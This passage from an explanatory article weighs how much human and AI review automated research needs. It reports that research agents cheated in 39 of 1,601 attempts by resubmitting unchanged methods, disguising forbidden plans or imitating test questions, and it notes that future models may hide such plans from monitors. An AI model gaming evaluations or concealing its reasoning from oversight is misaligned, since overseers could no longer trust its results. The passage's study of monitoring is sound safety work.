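Projects with a reliable score need much less human time. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods, but a person who wanted to use the results would need to review only the ten winners. At five a month, that would take one researcher two months. A small field could therefore supervise a lot of automated work on problems with good benchmarks, but it would run short of reviewers on open-ended questions, where someone has to read each project closely to judge its quality.

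### Could AI systems do the reviewing?

Companies could also use AI systems to filter the projects. If a filter correctly discarded four out of five, 100 full-time reviewers could handle 2,500 projects a month instead of 500. Anthropic already filters this way when it monitors its agents' behaviour. According to Mint, Anthropic's system flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

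The objection is that such a filter may not be trustworthy. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. Many tasks in alignment research have no clear standard of success and are hard for people to supervise. A company could be confident that it had aligned its next model when it hadn't.

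Adding more AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If each reviewer misses 20 per cent of errors and their mistakes are independent, three reviewers together will miss less than 1 per cent. Three copies of a model that all miss the same errors would still miss 20 per cent.

Chen and colleagues used Opus 4.8 both to do the research and to monitor it for cheating. The monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it had disguised a forbidden plan or imitated the test questions in its training data. None of these attempts became a reported result, but nobody knows how many others the monitor missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning,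 but warns that future models may not.

Human reviewers also miss errors, so a fair assessment would compare how often human and AI reviewers miss them. A laboratory could measure this by planting known errors in finished projects and counting how many each group catches. That would help with familiar kinds of error, but Bowkis and colleagues worry most about the kinds that nobody would think to plant.
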